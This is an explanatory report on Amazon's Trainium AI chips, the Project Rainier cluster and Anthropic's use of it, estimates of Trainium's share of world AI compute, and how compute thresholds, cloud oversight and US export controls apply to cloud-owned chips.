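# Amazon's Trainium chips and the concentration of frontier AI computing power

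## What is Amazon's Trainium fleet, and who uses it?

Trainium is a family of AI chips that Amazon designs and installs in its own data centers. Customers rent the chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. The largest known customer is Anthropic, which uses Trainium to train its Claude models and run them for users.

*Compute* is the computing power used for AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. *Training* produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. *Inference* is running the finished model for users. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. They measure data centers more crudely, by available electrical power in gigawatts (billions of watts). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and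 Oracle, which own the largest data centers, are called *hyperscalers*. Anthropic and OpenAI are *frontier developers*, companies that train some of the most capable models.

Amazon and Anthropic publish most of the figures on the Trainium fleet, and both benefit if it looks large. A figure may refer to chips already in use, capacity under contract, or a maximum stated as "up to" some number. These differences are important, but news reports often don't distinguish between them.

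### Annapurna Labs and the case for an in-house chip

Amazon bought the chip-design company Annapurna Labs in 2015, according to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, published on Amazon's own site. Besides Trainium, Amazon's chip business includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which handles networking, storage and security. In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a new organization under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president who also oversees AI models and quantum computing. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that DeSantis reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than to the head of AWS, and that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account. DeSantis therefore oversees both the people who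 design Amazon's AI chips and those who build its AI models, and he has said that Amazon means to use its chips to gain an advantage in building models.

Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are all accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nearly all the work of training or running a model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it is designed to handle any kind of task, while an accelerator gives much of its area to thousands of units that only multiply and add, all working at once. Keeping these units busy is difficult because, when a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory again for each new *token* (a word or piece of a word). Memory speed can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed. The links between chips also matter, since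 a frontier model is too large for one chip.

Amazon says it designs its own chips to reduce costs. In Amazon's 2026 shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 is another 30 to 40% better than Trainium2. Jassy expected the chips, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. A cloud company can also see how its machines are used, and Amazon (2026) says its chip designers work from data on real workloads, both its own and its customers', rather than from standard benchmarks.

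These figures come from a vendor, but they have some outside support. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark for inference. The two may compare differently in training.

Nvidia sells its chips, and buyers may install them where they like or resell them. Amazon has so far earned money from Trainium only by renting it out, although it plans to sell some chips outside AWS from 2027. Amazon keeps the machines it rents out and decides how much capacity each customer gets. It has already made such a decision with its Graviton chips. Jassy writes in his letter that two large customers asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026, and that Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

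Renting also makes the fleet hard for outsiders to count, since there are no sales to add up. Revenue is a poor substitute, partly because the published figures combine Trainium with Graviton and Nitro. Jassy put the annual rate of revenue from Amazon's chips at over $20 billion in the letter and at over $25 billion some months later. These figures also depend on whether Amazon rents or sells the chips. By Jassy's estimate, the $20 billion would have been about $50 billion if Amazon had sold that year's chips outright, because a sale brings in the whole price at once, while rent comes in over the five or six years a chip stays in service.

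### The chip generations

Trainium2, the chip that makes up most of the capacity Anthropic has reported, has a peak rate of 667 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,299 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Storing each number in 8 bits (binary digits) instead of 16 makes it less precise but lets the chip perform about twice as many operations per second. Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026, peaks at about 2,520 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a little under twice the Trainium2 rate. Real jobs run well below these peak rates.

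Amazon's own comparisons often show larger gains because they compare whole systems. Schultz credits the largest Trainium3 machine, an "UltraServer" of 144 linked chips, with 4.4 times the compute of the Trainium2 version, which has 64 chips. The new machine therefore has 2.25 times as many chips, each about 1.94 times as fast. Estimating the fleet's total compute from a count of chips requires the per-chip figure of 1.94.

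Gigawatt figures can also be misleading. Amazon says Trainium3 produces more than five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2. If that is even roughly right, a gigawatt of Trainium3 does far more inference than a gigawatt of Trainium2, so one can't tell how much compute a commitment in gigawatts will provide without knowing which chips will be used.

AWS set out its targets for Trainium4 in December 2026 at its annual re:Invent conference. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) lists ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth (how fast data arrives from memory) and twice the memory capacity, with a launch in the second half of 2027. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) adds that up to 1,152 of the chips will link into one system, and that the targets a year earlier were six times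 the performance and four times the bandwidth.

The sixfold target Amazon announced in December 2025 applied to 4-bit arithmetic; at 8 bits Amazon promised only a threefold gain. The tenfold figure may well rest on the same mixed comparison, so it would be a mistake to multiply Trainium3's 2,520 trillion by ten. The figure is also a design target for a chip that no customer can yet rent.

Trainium chips do a great deal of inference as well as training. Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon also launched a variant for inference, Trainium3SR, at the conference. It uses SRAM, a small and very fast kind of memory on the chip, to shorten the wait for each token. Amazon designed it alongside its own open-weight model, Ergo, and 智东西 reports that the two together reach 2,200 tokens per second.

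### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a cluster of Trainium2 machines that Amazon built for Anthropic and networked to share large jobs. It is centered on a campus in Indiana and extends to other data centers in the United States. Amazon and Anthropic announced it in December 2024. They said it would have "hundreds of thousands" of chips and five times the performance of the GPU clusters Anthropic had used to train its Claude 3 models, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. SemiAnalysis put the planned number of chips at 400,000.

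The Rainier cluster came into service in October 2025 and was larger than planned. Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reported that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips at launch. Together, these chips can perform at most about 3.3 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. Jassy said Anthropic was already using the cluster to train Claude 4 series models.

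The same week, Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* gave a much larger figure for Rainier, "up to 1 million" chips. Both figures can be correct, since the smaller counts chips already installed and the larger is a limit the project might grow to, but a reader who saw only the larger one would have thought the cluster was twice its actual size. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips in total to train and serve Claude, some of which may be outside Rainier.

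Claims that Rainier is the world's largest AI computing cluster also call for caution. Schultz's article describes it that way in the main text but as "one of the world's largest" in a picture caption. Anthropic uses the more modest wording.

### The users and what Amazon has promised them

The capacity figures below come from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement and from Schultz's article.

| User | In use | Contracted, with a date | Ceiling |
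|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 1 million Trainium2 chips (April 2026) | Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | No figure | 2 gigawatts, beginning in 2027 | None stated |
| Amazon Bedrock | Most of the service's inference; no chip count | None stated | None stated |
| Start-ups and other companies | No figure | None stated | None stated |

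Anthropic's entries can't simply be added together, because the gigawatt due in 2026 is the first part of the five. Anthropic describes the five gigawatts as new capacity, which would be in addition to the chips it already had. Only the first gigawatt has a delivery date. The agreement covers Graviton processors as well as Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, so some of the electricity may power ordinary processors. The five gigawatts for this one customer exceed the 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity that AWS added for all purposes in 2025, according to Jassy's letter.

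The 2026 capacity is due by the end of December. In the first days of that month, neither company appears to have reported how much of the gigawatt was running, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it arrived on time. The available evidence covers AWS as a whole. On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), or about 2.25 million a year. But that figure includes every make of accelerator, and AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If Nvidia accounts for about a million of each year's installations, something over a million could be Trainium. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and Amazon may not count chips the same way in both.

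A build-out at that pace makes delivery on schedule plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because Amazon has other customers waiting. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*, cites Jassy's statement that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. The business reporter 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports from the October call that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold in a year. These commitments measure demand and can grow without Amazon installing any more chips.

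The same goes for Jassy's remarks in the shareholder letter that Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was "nearly fully-subscribed" and customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4. When he wrote this, Trainium3 had only just begun to ship, and Trainium4 was about 18 months from broad availability.

OpenAI has committed to consume two gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS starting in 2027, but it is unclear when the full amount will be running. Trainium has so far depended heavily on one frontier developer, and it should have two from 2027.

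Amazon itself uses Trainium mainly for Bedrock, a service that lets companies use AI models from several developers without managing any machines. Jassy wrote in his letter that most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. On an earlier call, he had referred to the majority of "token usage", which The Next Platform took to mean tokens read and written on Trainium2 and sometimes on older Amazon chips. The majority of tokens may not be the majority of the computing work, because a large model requires far more arithmetic per token than a small one. Millward reports that Bedrock's token volume rose nearly 17-fold over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

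Some of what looks like Amazon's own demand for Trainium is demand for Claude. More than 100,000 customers run Claude through Bedrock, and Anthropic's agreement provides for extra Claude capacity there.

The remaining customers are numerous and, as far as published sources show, small. In late 2025, Constellation Research described Trainium2 as having a few very large customers, and Jassy expected Trainium3 to reach more. Schultz's list includes the robotics company Neura Robotics, Odyssey, which builds models that simulate physical surroundings, the AI developer Poolside, and Pinterest. Uber is piloting Trainium3 for training. Meta also has a large agreement for Amazon's chips, but it covers Graviton, not Trainium.

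Software has been one obstacle for smaller firms. Most AI developers write their code in PyTorch, a programming framework, and moving that code to a new kind of chip used to take months of rewriting and checking, work that Anthropic can take on far more easily than a start-up can. In October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, which runs existing PyTorch code on Trainium after one change of settings, according to Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*. Companies in drug discovery, finance and self-driving cars were already building on it by then.

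## How large a share of frontier AI computing power is it?

At the end of 2025, Amazon's own chips made up about 5% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Amazon owned about twice that share because it also buys Nvidia's GPUs. Trainium supplied about 11% of the compute that five leading frontier developers used, and Anthropic used most or all of that Trainium compute. These percentages are based on estimates by Epoch AI, an AI research institute, and are rough because Amazon doesn't report how many chips it installs each quarter.

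### Converting Trainium into H100-equivalents

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so one Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e and a million are about 660,000 H100e. One Trainium3 is about 1.27 H100e.

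The H100e unit leaves out memory, where Trainium2 compares better. Trainium2's memory bandwidth is 2.9 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis, against about 3.35 for the H100. By that measure, a Trainium2 equals nearly 0.9 of an H100. Epoch AI considers the H100e most accurate for training, in which arithmetic speed is usually the limit. For inference, the choice of measure can change the answer a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. It shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

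### How Epoch AI counts Amazon's chips

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Trainium chips starts from a company disclosure. Epoch AI can't divide revenue by the estimated price of a chip, as it does for Nvidia, because Amazon has so far only rented Trainium out. On February 5, 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. The count probably dates from February rather than December, but Epoch AI treats it as the best estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

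Analysts' estimates help divide that total by year, into about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. Epoch AI also counts Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. There may be 200,000 to a million of them, each with about 30% of Trainium2's power. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 920,000 H100e, and the older ones add between 40,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its February 2026 estimate for lack of evidence. The bank Morgan Stanley had forecast that about 180,000 Trainium3 chips would be produced in 2025, which would add about 230,000 H100e if they were all made and delivered.

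Before Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips by estimating that two Project Rainier campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million at the end of 2025, then guessing what fraction of the total this was. A version of that model gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published estimate, in January 2026, was 2.5 million, about 1.8 times Amazon's number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at just over 15 million H100e at that time, so Trainium2's share would have been about 11%. The corrected figures give less than 5%.

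Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Amazon than for any other chipmaker it tracks. Amazon's disclosure narrows the range of estimates for Trainium2, but it is a single figure from an interested party.

### How SemiAnalysis counts them

SemiAnalysis uses satellite imagery to forecast data center capacity by building and quarter for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It also models chip production, including how many Trainium chip packages (finished chips joined to their memory) manufacturers produce each quarter. It estimates that Trainium2 production was about four times as high in 2025 as in 2024, and that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in the first quarter of 2025 was only about 15% of what it was in the fourth quarter.

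Data center imagery and chip production figures can both mislead. A finished building may stand empty for months, and an image of its roof doesn't show which chips are inside. Packaged chips leave the factory well before servers reach a data center, so production runs ahead of usable capacity.

SemiAnalysis sells its detailed models to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check them. Epoch AI publishes its assumptions and much of its code, but it takes the timing of Trainium production and Anthropic's early capacity from SemiAnalysis. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

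### Chips designed, owned and used

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold or delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Amazon's share depends on whether one counts the chips it designed or the chips it owns. Anthropic's share is a separate figure because it uses chips from several designers and owners.

Nvidia designed the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that they owned about 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips. The remaining 29% of all AI compute, or 5.8 million H100e, included the other 40% of Nvidia's, so Nvidia's total was at most 14.5 million H100e, or 72% of the world total. Some of the 5.8 million came from Huawei and AMD, so Nvidia's real share was probably nearer two-thirds. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which a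 little over a million was probably Nvidia's. That leaves Google's TPUs with about a fifth of the world total, around four times Trainium's share.

Epoch AI estimates what Amazon owns by crediting it with every Trainium chip and adding its Nvidia purchases. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI estimates Amazon's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 8% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Those shares of roughly 13 million H100e of Nvidia chips come to a little over a million, so Amazon owned about as much Nvidia compute as Trainium compute. Amazon's capital spending is a poor check on this estimate because much of it goes to warehouses, but Epoch AI mostly rules out a 2025 share of 5% or less and considers 15% unlikely.

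Use is harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, starts from OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100e. Anthropic had published no such figure, but an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. From this and the size of the Indiana campus, Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic probably had 1 million H100e or more. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's compute, and it called the estimates more tentative than its usual data. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added medians and 90% intervals.

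| What is counted | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Amazon designed | About 1 million | 5% of chips sold |
| Chips Amazon owned | A little over 2 million | About 10% of chips sold |
| Chips Anthropic used | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | 7% of chips running |
| Chips OpenAI used | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 11% of chips running |
| Chips the five developers used | About 6.1 million | 38% of chips running |
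| Chips the five hyperscalers owned | About 14 million | 71% of chips sold |

The rows overlap. A Trainium2 chip in Indiana, for example, belongs in each of the first three rows because Amazon designed and owns it and Anthropic uses it.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that 16 million H100e were running, which assumes that a chip starts running one quarter after it is sold. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five developers' 6.1 million is just over half, so the finding that they used less than half depends on the delay. The developers' totals also exclude chips that cloud companies use to run the developers' models for their own customers, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. Epoch AI thinks that including these would raise Anthropic's total by about 25%.

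Trainium was probably the largest part of Anthropic's computing supply. The million or so Trainium2 chips at the two Rainier campuses provide about 680,000 H100e. That is 57% of the median estimate of Anthropic's total, or 40% to 80% across the estimate's interval, and 11% of the computing power the five developers used.

Estimates for 2026 are less complete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026, roughly as expected if the chips sold by December took a quarter to install. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e of computing power, about twice what Amazon's chip program had delivered in total by the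 start of the year.

If sales kept growing at that pace, the world total would reach roughly 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Amazon would need to add about 1.3 million Trainium3 chips during the year to stay at 5%. Its reported installation rate suggests somewhat over a million Trainium chips a year, so a share near 5% is still plausible, though this is an extrapolation and no outside count confirms it.

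### The Indiana campus

Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at the Indiana campus in October 2025. At 0.66 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, they come to about 330,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's May study gives the campus around 500,000 H100e at the end of that year. The study's figure looks like a chip count mistaken for H100-equivalents.

The figures differ because they are for different dates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a dated log of the site, lists seven buildings and 300,000 H100e in October 2025, which matches Amazon's count of chips. By December 23, four more buildings were running and the total was 471,000 H100e, or about 715,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI rounded that total up to 500,000 H100e.

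In the log, the site reaches 686,000 H100e in March 2026 and 818,000 in October. The log lists the site's chips as Trainium2, but the two newest buildings add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 for the older ones. Epoch AI uses a ratio close to 1,040 for later buildings that it expects to hold Trainium3. It seems to have assumed that the two newest buildings hold Trainium3 as well, so one can't convert the October figure into a number of Trainium2 chips.

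Epoch AI infers its opening dates from satellite images, partly using a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. The March figure implies a little over a million Trainium2 chips in Indiana. Another 320,000 or so in Mississippi would leave almost none of Amazon's 1.4 million for anyone else. Either Amazon received many more Trainium2 chips after February or some of the buildings were filled later than Epoch AI estimates.

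Most of the gigawatt that Anthropic expects by the end of 2026 must come from sites other than this campus, unless the companies are also counting buildings that opened shortly before they announced it in April. According to the log, only those two newest buildings have opened at the campus since the announcement, with 127 megawatts between them, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the next ones until March 2028.

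### From a fleet to a training run

Suppose that half a million Trainium2 chips all worked on one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, meaning that they achieved 40% of their peak 16-bit rate on average. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

500,000 × 667 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is an upper limit for a fleet of that size under those assumptions, and it doesn't describe any model Anthropic has trained. A longer run, or one in 8-bit arithmetic, could exceed it. A run is likely to use much less, because developers rarely give their whole fleet to one job. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Legal compute thresholds apply to the compute used for a particular model, so the size of a fleet doesn't show whether any model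 has crossed one.

Anthropic said in October 2025 that it was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips. At the time, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that these chips were spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of them ran inference.

This may be consistent with Anthropic's accounts, even though they show that most of its compute spending goes to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. The filing covers every make of chip, and Anthropic may do more of its research on TPUs and GPUs. Some inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts,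 and training then favors whatever earned the better grades. The chip performs inference to produce these attempts, known as *rollouts*, but their purpose is to train the model.

### What Trainium has been good at

Chen and Patel (2026) report in a SemiAnalysis article, *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for rollouts and for customer inference. They describe Trainium as historically great for inference but a poor fit for research training. A model in service changes slowly, so engineers can spend months tuning the software for it. Researchers try many designs, and each may need functions that the chip's software doesn't yet support.

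Trainium's older software made such work awkward. It compiled a program's instructions in batches, whereas researchers were used to each instruction running immediately, and it lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a job among many chips. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, published in December 2025, described another obstacle in how software can group a Trainium chip's cores and treat them as one. Most researchers preferred groups of eight, which AWS didn't plan to support until mid-2026, while expert engineers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted cores handled singly or in pairs.

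By October 2026 Chen and Patel had used Trainium3 with Amazon's new PyTorch software for a couple of weeks. They liked it but ran into bugs, and they judged it far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The evidence for Trainium is stronger on inference, where Trainium3 matched or beat the GB300 on cost in the InferenceX results in Chen, Shan and Gao's *AWS Challenger* (2026). Trainium's 5% of world compute has therefore probably been more useful for inference than for research, at least until recently.

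Little is public about which chips trained which Claude models. Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner in November 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*. Jassy mentioned only the Claude 4 series when he spoke about training on Rainier, and OODA Loop's *Amazon opens $11 billion AI data center in rural Indiana* describes frontier models being trained there entirely on Amazon's chips, without naming the models. None of these accounts gives the number of chips or the length of a run, or separates *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. All of these statements could be true even if a Claude model was pretrained on TPUs and used Trainium only for reinforcement learning.

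### How fast the developers' share could grow

Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's May study illustrates what happens if the two companies keep growing faster than everyone else. If their share starts at 20%, their compute quadruples each year, and the world's compute triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI rounds the last figure to about 80%.

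Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The growth rates come from only a couple of years of data, and 20% is the top of its range for the starting share. Evidence since May still points the same way. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, though, because prices change. Chips become cheaper per unit of computation, but the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

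As the two companies' share of the world's AI computing power approaches 100%, their growth has to slow to the industry's rate. Epoch AI calculates that for total compute to grow fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

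The illustration is about who uses the chips, and the hyperscalers could still own most of them throughout. But Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own. Broadcom disclosed $21 billion of orders from Anthropic for Google's TPUs and mentioned a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt is roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. If Broadcom delivers them all, Anthropic could own more compute than it was using from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

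## Do rules based on computing power reach chips that a cloud company designs and keeps?

Some of these rules do reach such chips. Laws with a compute threshold apply to whoever trains a model, so they cover a Claude model trained on Trainium just as they would one trained on Nvidia's chips. Export controls cover Trainium chips that Amazon ships abroad, even to its own data centers, but not those in Indiana. No US law appears to require Amazon to tell the government what its American customers train, and nobody has yet deployed hardware at scale that would let outsiders check.

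Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the main argument for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them and send them anywhere. Compute is detectable, since large data centers take up land and draw a lot of power. It is also excludable, meaning that owners can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, because one can count chips and multiply by their speed. Only a few companies can make the chips. A government can therefore find out who can build powerful models, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce its rules by cutting off supply.

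Most of this holds for Trainium. Epoch AI followed the construction of the Indiana campus from satellite images, and Amazon can withdraw a customer's capacity without recovering any hardware. The supply chain is as narrow as Nvidia's, because both companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Counting the chips is harder for outsiders, and Epoch AI's early estimate of the total was too high. A regulator that could demand Amazon's records wouldn't have this problem, but current laws mostly require other things.

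### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties.

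None of these laws mentions who makes or owns the chips. If Anthropic trains a model above a law's compute threshold on rented Trainium chips, the legal duties fall on Anthropic, not Amazon. The thresholds are also low relative to the fleet's capacity. Half a million Trainium2 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a day and 10²⁶ in about nine days, under the same assumptions that gave about 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days.

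Amazon can come under these laws as a developer in its own right. According to Xie and colleagues, its Ergo model has 1.1 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per active parameter per token:

6 × 55 × 10⁹ × number of tokens = training FLOP.

Ergo would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 30 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 300 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, Ergo could fall under the European rule while staying well below the Californian threshold, if only pretraining is counted.

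Every threshold relies on a number that the developer supplies, and this is its weak point. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer can estimate that number from the hardware (chips, peak speed, utilization and time) or from the model's design, as in the calculation above. Both methods depend on information that the developer holds. A cloud provider's usage records would be a natural way to check the estimate, but the AI Act doesn't require a company to report those records merely because it rents out the chips.

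### What Amazon can see as the cloud operator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large users, verify those users' claims about their work, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

Amazon already has much of the necessary information. It knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, exchanging data at regular intervals, while inference rises and falls with demand. Amazon can therefore estimate the size and kind of a job without reading the customer's code. Amazon has good commercial reasons not to read that code, and AWS tells customers that the design of its Nitro system prevents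 its staff from doing so.

Anthropic is an unusual customer because its engineers work with Amazon's on Trainium's software, so Amazon probably knows more about Anthropic's computing jobs than it could learn from usage records alone. But if Anthropic trained a model partly on another company's chips, Amazon's records would cover only part of the computing power used.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any customer among them that trains a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so even a final version wouldn't have applied to Anthropic.

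President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Project Rainier opened with more than three times the cluster threshold, so Amazon would have had to report its location and size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, nine months before Rainier opened.

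Congress has since considered a weaker measure. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It wouldn't give the government information about what American developers train.

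### Export controls and location checks

US export controls classify AI chips by speed, regardless of who designs them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into category 3A090, and computers that contain them fall into 4A090. Trainium2 has a TPP of about 10,700 (667 × 16), and Trainium3 has about 20,200. Exporters initially classify their own products, but there is little doubt about how Amazon's chips should be classified, because both have more than twice the threshold TPP.

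The controls apply to exports, including when Amazon ships Trainium servers that it still owns to an AWS data center in another country. Until recently, though, a Chinese company that couldn't buy such chips could rent them from a data center outside China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese firms this kind of access.

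The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) described its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million. A modest number of chips is enough to pass it:

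| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | About 10,700 | About 1,125 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| Trainium3 | About 20,200 | About 600 |

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among buildings, because the rule adds up compute across data centers that share resources over a network. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. An AWS site in Malaysia that began renting a large block of Trainium to a Chinese-owned firm would come under it, even if the chips were originally shipped for other customers. Data centers that were already serving such firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. To comply, AWS has to know where its large customers abroad and their parent companies are headquartered, which is some of the information the 2024 identification proposal would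 have required for those customers.

The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all countries where AWS has data centers. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipment, so Amazon can generally keep supplying its own sites in those countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier license requirements for several wider groups of countries. Those groups have included Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where AWS also operates.

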